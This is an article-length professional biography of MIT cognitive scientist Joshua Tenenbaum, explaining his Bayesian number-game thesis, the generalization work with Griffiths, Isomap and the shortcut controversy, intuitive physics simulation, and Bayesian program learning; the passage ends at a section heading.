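# Joshua Tenenbaum: a professional biography

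## Where did Tenenbaum train, and what did the doctorate show?

Joshua Brett Tenenbaum (born 1972) is an American cognitive scientist who teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he is a professor in the brain and cognitive sciences department. His field is computational cognitive science, in which researchers study the mind by building mathematical models or programs and comparing their behavior with people's. Much of his work concerns how people learn so much from so little evidence. For example, a child who has seen one horse and heard the word can often pick out other horses. Tenenbaum's 1999 doctoral thesis offered an explanation of this kind of learning, at least for simple concepts. The explanation relied on Bayesian inference, which updates the probability of each hypothesis by combining how plausible it was beforehand with how well it predicts the data.

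### Yale, Shepard and MIT

Tenenbaum earned a bachelor's degree in physics from Yale in 1993, then went to MIT for graduate school. He recalled arriving with the plan of doing "exactly what I'm doing now" in a 2019 interview with MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (*Josh Tenenbaum receives MacArthur Fellowship*). He also mentioned that his father was an early artificial intelligence researcher and his mother studied how children learn. As an undergraduate he worked with Roger Shepard, a cognitive psychologist at Stanford. He also tried a project on intuitive physics, people's ability to predict how objects will move, fall or support one another. He told The Tech that the project came too early, and that his MIT group returned to the subject only when video-game software had made it practical to model.

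Tenenbaum's advisor at MIT was Whitman Richards, a professor in the Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences. In the acknowledgments of his thesis, *A Bayesian Framework for Concept Learning* (1999), Tenenbaum thanked Richards for "the freedom to go where my heart and mind led me" and Roger Shepard for a critical reading of the work. Twenty years later, he said he still thought about their lessons daily.

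Published accounts of these years disagree on small details. Short profiles from the MacArthur Foundation (*Joshua Tenenbaum*) and the World Economic Forum (*Josh Tenenbaum*) list the Yale degree as a bachelor of science, while the MIT Siegel Family Quest for Intelligence's *Joshua Tenenbaum* lists a bachelor of arts. The evidence slightly favors the BS. Some summaries misleadingly place the contact with Shepard "at Yale". It took place during Tenenbaum's Yale years, but Shepard taught at Stanford. An alumni article about Tenenbaum's father dates the doctorate to 1998, but the correct year is 1999, as shown by MIT's thesis record and the thesis title page, dated 15 February 1999.

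After his doctorate, Tenenbaum did a "brief postdoc" at the MIT AI Lab, according to *Josh Tenenbaum*, a profile from MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). He began teaching at Stanford the same year, so the postdoc must have been very short.

### The number game

The thesis opens by contrasting how machines and children learn. Learning programs of the late 1990s needed thousands of labeled images to tell handwritten digits apart. Tenenbaum pointed out that six-year-olds pick up five or more words a day from a few examples each, and that adults rarely volunteer examples of what a word does *not* refer to. Psychologists had two standard explanations of how a learner goes beyond the examples. Either the learner tests candidate rules and rejects those the examples contradict, or judges how similar a new object is to the examples. Tenenbaum thought neither explanation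 was sufficient on its own, and used a guessing game to show why.

In the number game, a computer program accepts some whole numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest, following a simple concept such as "even numbers" or "between 30 and 45". The player sees one or more accepted numbers, picked at random, and guesses which others the program accepts. After seeing only 16, 32 seems slightly more likely than 30, and 17 more likely than 87, but few people would be confident about either comparison. If the computer also shows 8, 2 and 64, most people settle on the powers of two, even though the four examples are consistent with 2⁹⁶ possible sets of numbers (more than a billion billion billion), including the even numbers and the powers of two without 32.

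Tenenbaum's model starts from a *hypothesis space*, a list of the sets of numbers that a person might plausibly consider. Each hypothesis *h* on the list has a *prior*, p(*h*), which is its probability before any examples appear. It also has a *likelihood*, p(*X* | *h*), the probability of seeing the examples *X* if *h* were the true concept. Bayes' rule combines them into the *posterior*, the probability of *h* in the light of the examples:

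p(*h* | *X*) = p(*X* | *h*) p(*h*) / Σ p(*X* | *h*′) p(*h*′)

The sum below the line runs over every hypothesis *h*′ on the list and makes the posteriors add up to 1.

Most of the model's power comes from the likelihood. If a concept has |*h*| members and the computer picks one at random, each member has a chance of 1/|*h*| of coming up. For *n* independent picks the chances multiply:

p(*X* | *h*) = (1/|*h*|)ⁿ

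This holds when *h* contains all the examples; otherwise the likelihood is zero. Tenenbaum called the consequence the size principle. Among hypotheses that fit the examples, smaller ones gain probability, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

Between 1 and 100 there are 50 even numbers but, in Tenenbaum's count, only six powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64). The single example 16 therefore has a likelihood of 1/6 under "powers of two" and 1/50 under "even numbers", a ratio of about 8 to 1. After the four examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, the likelihoods are 1/1,296 and 1/6,250,000, a ratio of about 4,800 to 1. In *Bayesian concept learning*, a teaching chapter that summarizes the thesis, Murphy (2006) describes the intuition as avoiding suspicious coincidences. If the program accepted every even number, four random picks would be unlikely to all be powers of two.

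Size alone would give silly answers, though. "Powers of two except 32" has five members instead of six, so after the same four examples its likelihood is about twice that of "powers of two". Only a lower prior can make it the less probable hypothesis. If people find the version without 32 a hundred times less plausible to begin with, "powers of two" still leads by nearly 50 to 1 after the four examples, and it would take 26 examples in a row without 32 for the odd hypothesis to become more probable. Examples can also outweigh a prior that favors the larger set. Someone who thought "even numbers" ten times as plausible as "powers of two" at the outset would lean slightly towards "even numbers" after seeing 16, but would favor "powers of two" by almost 500 to 1 after all four examples.

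The prior also reflects context. Given 1,200, 1,500, 900 and 1,400 as examples from an arithmetic program, people would think 400 more likely than 1,183 to be another example. If the same four numbers were healthy levels of some substance in the blood, they would think 1,183 more likely.

### From similarity to a rule

A player still has to judge new numbers, often without knowing which hypothesis is right. The model handles this by averaging. The probability that a new number *y* belongs to the concept *C* is the total posterior of all the hypotheses that contain *y*:

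p(*y* ∈ *C* | *X*) = Σ p(*h* | *X*), summed over every *h* that contains *y*

Murphy gives an illustration with just three hypotheses, all with equal priors: the powers of two, the even numbers, and all the numbers up to 100. The table shows how likely the program is to accept each of three test numbers with these hypotheses. In the last column, every hypothesis that fits the examples counts equally, however many numbers it contains.

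| Test number | After 16 | After 16, 8, 2, 64 | After 16, 8, 2, 64, without the size principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 88 | 0.15 | 0.0002 | 0.67 |
| 87 | 0.05 | 0.00001 | 0.33 |

After one example, the answers are graded and look like judgments of similarity, since 88 has more in common with 16 than 87 does. After four examples, one hypothesis has nearly all the probability, and the answers look like a rule. The model produces both patterns with the same calculation, without switching between a similarity mode and a rule mode, and the pattern depends on how widely the posterior spreads.

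Without the size principle, the model's generalizations never sharpen, as the last column shows. Shepard's earlier theory of generalization, which Tenenbaum credited as an inspiration, averaged over hypotheses without this principle, as did parallel work in machine learning. Tenenbaum added the assumption that examples are drawn from the concept itself. This assumption can fail. If the player had chosen 16, 8, 2 and 64 and the program had only labeled them as accepted, the fact that all four are powers of two would reflect the player's choices and give no reason to prefer the smaller set.

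The Bayesian approach to the mind predates Tenenbaum, who placed the thesis in a line of "rational" theories that already included work by Shepard and the psychologist John Anderson. Tenenbaum also noted in the thesis that Stephen Muggleton, a computer scientist, had independently reached similar conclusions about learning from positive examples. The MacArthur Foundation counts Tenenbaum among the first to apply probabilistic models to human learning, which seems fair for concept learning in particular. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists concept learning first among the many mental abilities that researchers have since modeled in Bayesian terms.

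### What people did

Eight people from around MIT played the number game for the thesis. Each saw eight sets of examples. Two sets held a single number, 16 or 60. The other six held four numbers each and formed three pairs, each sharing a number. For example, 16 appeared once with numbers that fit an arithmetical rule (16, 8, 2, 64) and once with close neighbors (16, 23, 19, 20). For every set, participants rated how likely the program was to accept each of 30 test numbers, on a scale from 1 to 7. The instructions described the examples as randomly chosen, as the size principle requires.

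With one example, people gave most numbers a moderate to low chance. With four examples that fit a rule, their ratings became nearly all or nothing, and they chose the narrowest simple rule that fit. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, they accepted multiples of ten, although multiples of five and even numbers fit just as well. With four neighboring numbers, the ratings fell gradually with distance, dropping below an even chance two or three steps beyond the highest or lowest example.

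The model that Tenenbaum compared with these ratings had 5,090 hypotheses. Forty were mathematical, such as primes, squares, and multiples and powers of small numbers. The other 5,050 were intervals, one for every run of consecutive numbers from 1 to 100. The model reproduced all three patterns but missed some details. People gave single examples more benefit of the doubt than the model did, and they almost never gave the top rating to a number they had not seen, even when it fit the rule. Their ratings also changed abruptly near multiples of ten, as if 50 and 60 were natural places for an interval to end.

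The published version, *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, reported an R² of 0.91 between the model's predictions and the average ratings, again from eight people (an R² of 1 would be a perfect linear match). A version of the model that kept the averaging but dropped the size principle reached 0.74. One that always chose the smallest fitting hypothesis, with no averaging, reached 0.47.

The 0.91 is limited evidence by itself, because the model had two adjustable settings, the sample was tiny, and averaging over people smooths out individual noise. The reduced versions of the model provide better evidence, because each fails where the theory predicts. Without the size principle, the model does well on single examples, but its predictions stay vague when people become decisive. Without averaging over hypotheses, it does well on the sets that fit a rule but generalizes far too narrowly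 elsewhere. In the small hypothesis space that the thesis uses for illustration, the smallest set containing 16 is the powers of four, so this version would accept only 4, 16 and 64.

Two companion experiments tested whether the same principles could explain different speeds of learning. *Bayesian Modeling of Human Concept Learning* describes one in which six people each completed 216 trials with dots on a screen that stood for healthy levels of insulin and cholesterol. They had to guess the rectangle the dots came from. They drew it well beyond the dots when the dots were few or widely spread, and more tightly as the number of dots rose from 2 to 50. In a word-learning task with photographs, by contrast, seeing three dalmatians labeled with a made-up word was enough for people to take the word to mean dalmatians.

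Tenenbaum's explanation depends on how much the hypotheses overlap. Countless rectangles of almost the same size can be drawn around the same dots, so the size principle separates them slowly. "Dalmatians" is a much smaller set than "dogs", so a few examples are enough to tell which is meant. The number game includes both situations, which is why the same eight people could respond differently after 16, 8, 2, 64 than after 16, 23, 19, 20. This is probably the most persuasive part of the thesis, because a theory that just added a similarity module to a rule module would still need an account of when each one applies.

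### What the modeler supplies

All of these results depend on hypotheses and priors that somebody had to write down. For the number game, Tenenbaum began with earlier data on how similar people find the digits 0 to 9. Clustering those judgments produced arithmetical groups, such as 2, 4 and 8, and runs of consecutive numbers, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4. Collecting the same data for every pair of numbers up to 100 was impractical, so he extended the list of groups by hand and conceded that his particular choices were arbitrary.

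He also gave two-thirds of the prior probability to the 40 mathematical hypotheses as a group, so each had, on average, about 250 times the prior of an interval. He chose these settings by intuition before running the experiment, which gives some protection against tuning the model to fit the results, though the published version used one-half instead of two-thirds.

The head start matters little for 16, 8, 2 and 64. The smallest interval that holds all four numbers runs from 2 to 64 and has 63 members, so the size principle by itself favors "powers of two" over that interval by about 12,000 to 1. The choice of hypotheses on the list matters far more. If "powers of two" were missing, no number of examples would lead the model to it. If "powers of two except 32" were present with an ordinary prior, the model would rank it above "powers of two". A good fit therefore supports the hypotheses,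 priors and random sampling together, but cannot show that people's minds contain this particular list.

The same freedom makes it easy to adjust the model when its predictions fail. Tenenbaum suggested accounting for the jumps at multiples of ten by raising the prior probability of intervals that end there. The suggestion is sensible, but he made it after seeing the data. In the wider dispute over Bayesian models of the mind, one complaint was later that they leave room for such adjustments.

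Tenenbaum acknowledged several limits of his Bayesian model of concept learning. He wrote that he had "no simple answer" to where priors come from, and argued that a theory of concept learning should explain how prior knowledge and examples together produce generalization, leaving the origin of that knowledge to other theories. The model also ignores the order of the examples, which probably matters to people, and it can't be called rational when the hypothesis space leaves out the true concept. He didn't think that anyone consciously weighs 5,000 hypotheses. When asked afterwards, participants said they used a rule if one popped out and otherwise judged by closeness. He took the model to describe the problem that these shortcuts approximately solve.

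Later work has partly automated the listing of hypotheses. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, Ellis (2023) used a language model, an AI system trained to predict text, to propose hypotheses as ordinary sentences. Ellis then reweighted them using a prior and a likelihood, much as in the thesis, but estimated the prior from human judgments instead of setting it by hand. The resulting model could predict people's answers on learning problems about numbers and sets.

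## What did Tenenbaum do at Stanford, and what is Isomap?

In 1999 Tenenbaum became an assistant professor of psychology at Stanford, with a courtesy (secondary) appointment in computer science, according to MIT CSAIL. He returned to MIT as a faculty member in 2002. His note in *Science* from 4 January 2002 lists MIT as his current address, so he had probably moved by the start of that year.

At Stanford, Tenenbaum worked with a doctoral student, Thomas Griffiths, to extend a theory of Shepard's. He also published Isomap, an algorithm that finds a low-dimensional map of data by measuring distances along the surface where the data lie. Isomap does not use Bayesian inference and is mainly a tool for analyzing data, though Tenenbaum hoped it would also help explain how the brain represents the changing appearance of objects.

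### Griffiths and the law of generalization

Griffiths came to Stanford from the University of Western Australia, hoping to work with Shepard or David Rumelhart, a pioneer of neural network models of the mind. Neither was taking students, but Tenenbaum picked out his application and became his advisor. When Tenenbaum left for MIT, Griffiths went too, as an exchange student, and received his Stanford doctorate in 2005. The two became long-term collaborators.

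Their 2001 paper, *Generalization, Similarity, and Bayesian Inference*, builds on a law that Shepard had proposed in 1987. Shepard considered a learner who meets one example with some consequence, such as a worm that is good to eat, and has to guess which other things share it. He placed the possibilities in a "psychological space", a map on which things that seem alike lie close together. The law states that the probability of generalizing from the example falls off roughly exponentially with distance *d* on this map:

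g(*d*) ≈ e^(−*kd*)

The constant *k* sets how steeply the probability falls. If the probability halves over the first unit of distance, it halves again over each further unit, to a quarter and then an eighth. Shepard found this pattern in a wide range of experiments with people and animals.

He explained it by averaging over hypotheses, a method the number-game model later used. Here the hypotheses are all the regions of the map that contain the example. Worms close to the example fall inside most of these regions, and distant worms fall inside few. The shape of the curve depends surprisingly little on how large the learner expects the region to be.

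Shepard's derivation covered one example at a time. Tenenbaum and Griffiths extended it to several by adding the size principle from the thesis. Suppose that a doctor has measured a hormone in *n* healthy patients, and that the smallest range containing all the measurements has width *w*. If a range wider by *d* was equally plausible beforehand, its probability relative to the narrow range is now

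(*w* / (*w* + *d*))ⁿ

For patients with values between 50 and 60, a range twice as wide is 1/4 as probable as the narrow one after two patients, and 1/256 as probable after eight. The preference for the narrow range is weaker when the examples are more spread out. With three patients spanning 10 units, a range 10 units wider is 1/8 as probable, but with three patients spanning 30 units, it is 0.42 times as probable. Both effects match the rectangles that people drew in the thesis experiment. It is hard to explain why more examples make people generalize less far with rival models that add up a separate exponential curve around each example, because in those models another example nearby tends to raise the estimate for a new item.

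The paper also dropped the requirement that things be points in a space. The psychologist Amos Tversky had described objects as sets of features, with similarity depending on which features two objects share and which they don't. Psychologists usually treated this as the main alternative to Shepard's approach. Tenenbaum and Griffiths showed that their formula for generalizing from *x* to *y* could be rearranged as

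p(*y* ∈ *C* | *x*) = 1 / (1 + *A*/*B*)

Here *B* is the total weight of the hypotheses that contain both *x* and *y*, and *A* is the total weight of those that contain *x* but not *y*. If each hypothesis stands for a feature, the formula is a special case of one that Tversky had proposed. It also gives a reason for Tversky's finding that *x* can seem more similar to *y* than *y* does to *x*. Suppose the two share four equally weighted features, *x* has one of its own and *y* has four. The probability of generalizing from *x* to *y* is then 0.8, but from *y* to *x* it is only 0.5.

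This explains similarity only if similarity depends on generalization, and Tenenbaum and Griffiths acknowledged that psychologists did not understand well how the two were related. One published commentary argued that their account missed important facts about how people compare things, and suggested studying how comparison gives people the hypotheses that the Bayesian model takes as given.

### The problem Isomap solves

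Shepard made his psychological maps with multidimensional scaling (MDS), a family of methods that take a table of distances and place points so that the distances between them match the table. Isomap builds on MDS but changes the input distances.

A 64-by-64-pixel grayscale picture has 4,096 brightness values, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. If a set of pictures shows one head and only its left-right turn, up-down tilt and the direction of the light vary, three numbers are enough to identify any picture in the set. The pictures lie on a curved three-dimensional surface, or *manifold*, inside the larger space. Dimensionality reduction here means finding those three coordinates from the raw pictures.

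The standard tools in 2000 were principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the straight directions along which data vary most, and classical MDS, which gives the same result as PCA when its input is straight-line distances. Both work well for data on or near a flat surface. They fail on a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled into a spiral, because two points on neighboring layers are close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet.

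Tenenbaum presented a first version of Isomap at the 1997 NIPS conference on machine learning, while he was still a doctoral student. In *Mapping a manifold of perceptual observations*, he applied it to 10,000 computer-generated pictures of a face and recovered the two viewing angles, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.95. This version used a randomly chosen tenth of the data as the nodes of a network, and its final map preserved only the rank order of distances. He published the well-known version in *Science* in December 2000 with Vin de Silva, a mathematician at Stanford, and John Langford, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon. *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* notes that the earlier method needed about ten times as much data and lacked the new one's mathematical guarantees.

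### Three steps and a semicircle

The 2000 algorithm works as follows:

1. Link each point to its neighbors, either all the points within a chosen radius ε or the *K* nearest ones. Each link is as long as the straight-line distance between its ends.
2. Find the shortest path through the links between every pair of points. The algorithm starts with the direct links and checks, for each point *k* in turn, whether going from *i* to *j* through *k* is shorter than the best route so far.
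3. Apply classical MDS to these path lengths. This means squaring them, subtracting row and column averages, multiplying by −½, and taking coordinates from the leading eigenvectors of the resulting matrix, which are the directions in which the points spread out most.

Five points equally spaced along a semicircle of radius 1 make a small example. Adjacent points are 0.77 apart, and the two ends are 2 apart in a straight line and 3.14 apart along the arc. With a neighborhood radius of 1, only adjacent points are linked, so the shortest path between the ends has four links and is about 3.06 long. This is slightly shorter than the arc because each link cuts across the curve. With nine points and links only between adjacent ones, the path would be 3.12 long. MDS then places the five points at equal intervals on a straight line, which is the right one-dimensional map.

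The result depends on the radius:

| Neighborhood radius | Which points have links | Distance between the ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adjacent points | 3.06 |
| 1.5 | Points up to two places apart | 2.83 |
| 1.9 | Points up to three places apart | 2.61 |
| 2 | All points | 2.00 |

At radius 2 (counting points exactly 2 apart as neighbors), the ends link directly and the map fails. Every path length is then a straight-line distance, so MDS reproduces the original semicircle. A one-dimensional map would put the points at −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1, with the outer gaps less than half as wide as the inner ones. A radius below 0.77 also fails, because no point has any neighbors.

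Tenenbaum and his co-authors proved that with enough data, path lengths come arbitrarily close to true distances along the surface. Isomap therefore recovers the correct map for any surface that could be flattened into a region without holes or dents, however folded it is in the larger space. The guarantee doesn't cover a hemisphere or the surface of a doughnut, because neither can be flattened without distortion. The amount of data needed can be impractically large if the surface curves sharply or its folds lie close together.

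### Faces and handwritten twos

The main demonstration used 698 computer-generated pictures of a face, each represented in 4,096 dimensions. Isomap linked each picture to its six nearest neighbors and produced a three-dimensional map. One coordinate had a correlation of 0.99 with the left-right turn of the head, another 0.90 with its up-down tilt, and the third 0.92 with the direction of the light. PCA and MDS did not identify these factors or show that there were three.

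The second demonstration used 1,000 handwritten 2s from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images with 784 pixels each. The two most important dimensions of the map corresponded to the loop at the bottom of the digit and the arch at the top. In a six-dimensional version, the images along a straight line between two distant 2s changed smoothly from one to the other. Isomap also found nonlinear structure in these images that PCA and MDS missed.

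The faces are stronger evidence than the digits, because the true factors behind the face images were known and the map could be checked against them. The digits had no known answer, and Tenenbaum and his coauthors conceded that these data had no clear manifold geometry. Their general measure of fit compares each method's map with that method's own estimate of the distances. A good score for Isomap therefore means that its path lengths fit into a few dimensions, but it doesn't establish that those lengths are correct.

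The same issue of *Science* carried a different solution, Roweis and Saul's *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction by Locally Linear Embedding* (2000). Their method, LLE, avoids estimating distances between faraway points. It describes each point as a weighted combination of its neighbors, then looks for a low-dimensional map in which the same weights work. On the semicircle, each inner point is best described as half of one neighbor plus half of the other, and equally spaced points on a line fit that description exactly. LLE needs less computation on large data sets, but Isomap better preserves the overall layout. De Silva and Tenenbaum later made Isomap faster and extended it to more kinds of surface.

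### The dispute over shortcuts

Balasubramanian and Schwartz, two researchers at Boston University, made the most direct criticism of Isomap in *The Isomap Algorithm and Topological Stability* (2002). They argued that the basic idea was old, because researchers had been flattening maps of the brain's folded surface since 1989 by measuring distances along it and applying MDS. Isomap's new step was to use nearest neighbors to decide which points are connected, and they argued that this step was unreliable. If noise moves a few points off the surface, a link can connect one fold to the next. Even one such shortcut can change many path lengths and ruin the map.

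They demonstrated this with the original Isomap code and Swiss roll data. After they added a little noise, a neighborhood radius of 5, which had worked on the clean data, produced a badly folded map. They also argued that nobody could choose the right radius without already knowing the shape of the surface.

Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford published their reply alongside. On priority, they pointed out that brain-flattening programs start from a mesh that already records which points are connected, whereas Isomap starts from loose points. On noise, they showed that a radius of 4.6 gave a good map of the same noisy data. They also proposed choosing the radius by trying many values and looking for a range in which the map fits the path lengths well and few points are cut off from the rest. With 1,000 points, this worked as long as the standard deviation of the noise stayed below about 12% of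 the gap between layers of the roll. With 2,000 points, the limit was about 20%.

For this example at least, the reply answers the claim that choosing a radius requires knowing the shape in advance. It also shows that noise narrows the range of usable radii, from 3.5 to 6.2 on the clean roll to only 3.5 to 4.6 on the noisy one. The authors accepted that with enough noise no radius would avoid shortcuts, and added that LLE seemed to have the same problem.

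### Isomap in 2025 and 2026

Isomap is still known for this weakness. In their 2025 review, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and 19 other specialists write that Isomap works well for smooth curved surfaces with little noise but is very sensitive to shortcuts. They list it among widely used methods, but not among the six popular ones they test.

To visualize large data sets, most researchers now use t-SNE (2008) or UMAP (2018). Both are designed to keep each point's neighbors close, and they give much less weight to the distances between faraway points. This helps because in data with thousands of dimensions, distances are often nearly equal and carry little information. Zhang, Ding and Jin (2026), in *A Comparative Study of UMAP and Other Dimensionality Reduction Methods*, call both methods widely used and leave Isomap out of their comparison.

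However, when de Bodt and colleagues mapped 20,300 cells from lab-grown primate brain tissue of different ages, the newer methods t-SNE and UMAP split the cells into clusters and hid their continuous development. PHATE, a 2019 method, showed it. Of these methods, PHATE is the closest to a successor to Isomap, since it also applies a form of MDS to distances computed from a graph. Its distances reflect random walks over many routes instead of the single shortest path, so one false link distorts them less.

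Researchers still use Isomap when they expect their data to have a smooth, continuous shape, with several recent examples in neuroscience. In *Spatial reasoning via recurrent neural dynamics in mouse retrosplenial cortex*, a study done largely at MIT, Voigts, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2025) used it to make three-dimensional plots of brain activity in navigating mice. *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity* describes a similar use with cells in the mouse hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory. Outside neuroscience, *Manifold Learning with Implicit Physics Embedding for Reduced-Order Flow-Field Modeling* (2026) applies Isomap to simplified models of fluid flow.

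Choo, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared Isomap with other methods in *Recurrent latent dynamics in spinal circuits enable a digital twin of autonomic state transitions*. They recorded neurons in the spinal cords of rats while electrical stimulation briefly lowered their blood pressure. Isomap turned the activity into a loop that followed the fall and recovery of the pressure. In seven trials, PCA, LLE and an autoencoder (a neural network that compresses data) all failed to produce a clean loop. Isomap also preserved distances along the surface best, as it is designed to do. Its first two dimensions also tracked blood pressure best, which is more telling. The comparison did not include t-SNE, UMAP or PHATE, which have largely replaced Isomap, so it doesn't show that Isomap works better than they do.

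Researchers have also applied Isomap to large language models (LLMs). In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) measured how easily a simple classifier could distinguish emotions using a model's internal activity, and used the results as distances. Classical MDS arranged the emotions in a rough V, with neutral at the point and positive and negative emotions along the two arms. Isomap appeared to straighten the V into a line running from negative to positive. Choi and Weber call the curvature modest and find that straight-line methods still approximate the structure well. The main analysis also used only 16 to 20 emotions per model, so the graph of neighbors is very sparse compared with the one built from 698 face images in 2000.

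## What has the MIT group built, and with whom?

Tenenbaum returned to MIT as an assistant professor in 2002, according to MIT Technology Review's *Boosting AI’s IQ* (2018). He joined the Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences (BCS), where he had earned his doctorate. He was an associate professor by 2007 and later became a full professor. He also leads research in CSAIL.

His research group is the Computational Cognitive Science group. Charles Kemp, one of its first doctoral students, spent five years there. In *The acquisition of inductive constraints*, Kemp (2008) remembered an office where writing covered the walls and sometimes the windows. The group usually starts with the problem a mind has to solve, then looks for the psychological and neural processes. Griffiths and colleagues (2010) call this a "function-first" strategy. Many neural network researchers instead start from what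 neural processes can do.

### Models that run forwards and backwards

In the number game, each hypothesis was a set of numbers. Judging whether a stack of plates will topple, or what another person wants, takes richer hypotheses. The group uses generative models, which describe the process that produces the data. They can run such a model forward to simulate what will happen, or invert it to infer the probable causes of what did happen. A probabilistic program is a generative model written as a computer program that makes random choices.

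Suppose a program picks a heavy or a light block with equal probability and then bumps the table. A heavy block slides with probability 0.1, and a light one with probability 0.6. In 1,000 runs, about 50 of the 500 heavy blocks slide and 300 of the 500 light ones do, so the predicted probability of a slide is 0.35. To infer the block's weight from a slide, we can discard the runs in which nothing slid. Of the 350 that remain, 300 have a light block, so the block is light with probability of about 0.86, which is also the answer Bayes' rule gives.

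Programs can also repeat steps and reuse parts, so they can describe complicated processes compactly. Noah Goodman, a postdoc in the group, worked with Tenenbaum on the idea that concepts are probabilistic programs. In *On the Nature and Origin of Intuitive Theories*, Ullman (2015) used Church, a programming language for such models, to describe how objects move under different masses, frictions and forces.

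Tenenbaum's thesis had left open where prior knowledge comes from. Kemp, supervised by Tenenbaum, gave a partial answer using hierarchical Bayesian models, which learn at several levels at once. For example, a child who knows a few names for toys might notice that things with the same name tend to share a shape, whatever their color. A higher level of the model turns this pattern into an expectation about names in general, so one example of a new word is enough to guess its meaning well. Another of Kemp's models learned which structure, such as a tree, chain or ring, best described a set of things, choosing from options supplied by the modeler.

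### Will the tower fall?

In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine", a mental counterpart of the software that moves objects in video games. Peter Battaglia was a postdoc in the group, and Jessica Hamrick had joined it as an undergraduate. Their model starts with a tower of blocks and shifts each block slightly at random, because people don't see positions exactly. It adds a random force about as strong as a light tap, runs the physics forward and records what share of the blocks fall. Its prediction is the average over many runs.

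Thirteen people each saw 60 towers of ten blocks six times and rated how likely each tower was to fall. Their answers were right only 66% of the time. The noisy model's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with their average ratings, compared with 0.64 for exact physics. One tower that shows why was so delicately balanced that it would stand, but almost any small shift would bring it down. The noisy model predicted that it would fall, and people rated it among the least stable.

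Participants saw the outcome after each answer, but practice doesn't seem to explain the results, because another ten people, who got no feedback, gave very similar ratings. According to MIT Technology Review, Tenenbaum's daughter, then eight or nine, was the first to try the task. She found a way to get a perfect score, and the team rewrote the experiment.

Four more experiments changed the question or the scene. The table compares the full model with versions that lack one ingredient.

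| Task | Correlation with people's judgments | Without one ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Will the tower fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 (no noise) |
| Which way will it fall? | 0.80 | 0.61 (no noise) |
| Will it fall, with heavy and light blocks? | 0.80 | 0.63 (equal masses) |
| Which way, with heavy and light blocks? | 0.78 | 0.41 (equal masses) |
| Which color of block will fall off a bumped table? | 0.89 | 0.68 (obstacles on the table ignored) |

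The later experiments are stronger evidence than the first. Battaglia and colleagues chose the amount of noise to fit the first set of ratings, then used the same amount to predict the direction of the fall. They also fitted the difference in mass in the third experiment and kept it for the fourth. Some parts of the model mattered less than others. In one version of the last task, an arrow showed the direction of the bump, and a model that ignored the arrow did only slightly worse (0.82 instead of 0.86), a difference that could be due to chance.

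People probably run only a few simulations in their heads for each judgment, not hundreds. The team estimated about three to seven, based on how much people's answers varied.

The team also tested whether people could be relying on features such as the tower's height and the blocks' positions, without simulating. These features predicted the ratings less well, but that rules out only the combinations the team tried. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* notes that general rules about physical behavior might be as flexible as simulation. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* cites experiments in which people seemed to use a quick, fairly inflexible shortcut, and calls the debate unresolved. The block-tower study provides good evidence that people's physical judgments take uncertainty into account, but weaker evidence that people make those judgments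 by simulating.

### Learning a character from one example

In 2009, Tenenbaum began a project on one-shot learning, which means learning a new concept from a single example, with Brenden Lake, a graduate student, and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a postdoc. They collected 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems, recording both the images and the pen strokes. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, represented each character as a small program for drawing it. Their method, Bayesian program learning (BPL), invents a character as follows:

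1. Choose how many strokes it has, and how many smaller movements make up each stroke.
2. Build the strokes from a library of common pen movements.
3. Choose where each stroke begins, either independently or at the start, at the end or along an earlier stroke.
4. Draw the character, with small random variations each time.

BPL learned its library and the probabilities of these choices from 30 alphabets. Given one image of an unfamiliar character, it searches for the drawing programs most likely to have produced the image. It can then calculate how probable a second image would be if the same program had produced both.

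In the main test, people and programs saw one new character and had to find another example of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

| Learner | Error rate |
|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Neural network designed for one-shot learning | 8.0% |
| BPL without learned knowledge of how drawings of a character vary | 11.0% |
| Standard image-recognition network | 13.5% |
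| BPL limited to one stroke per character | 14.0% |
| Hierarchical deep model | 34.8% |

BPL also needed less background training. With only five alphabets to learn from, its error rate was still about 4%, while the standard network's rose to 22–24%. The comparison was not quite equal, however, because BPL learned from recorded pen strokes as well as images, while the networks had only the images. Lake and colleagues had also built into BPL the knowledge that pen strokes produce characters.

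In a "visual Turing test", judges saw nine drawings of a new character by people and nine by BPL, and had to say which set came from the machine. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and only 3 of 48 judges did reliably better than chance. When judges watched movies of the characters being drawn, they were right 59% of the time. In another version, people and BPL invented new characters to fit an unfamiliar alphabet, and judges were right 49% of the time. The result covers a narrow skill. BPL does not explicitly represent symmetry or parallel lines, for instance, or the fact that the bar across a 7 is optional.

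The comparison with neural networks is the most dated of the results. It used networks from 2015, and even then the one designed for the task made about 40% fewer errors than the standard one. Lake and colleagues expected that neural networks might catch up by adopting BPL's principles. Their figures are therefore little evidence of whether BPL would beat a neural network in 2026. The comparisons between the full BPL and its reduced versions are still more useful, because they don't depend on how good the neural networks were. They show that building characters from parts and learning from earlier alphabets both helped BPL.

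Some of the group's former members now combine the two approaches. Kevin Ellis, a former graduate student of Tenenbaum's according to the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), paired a language model with Bayesian inference in 2023.

### What babies infer from effort

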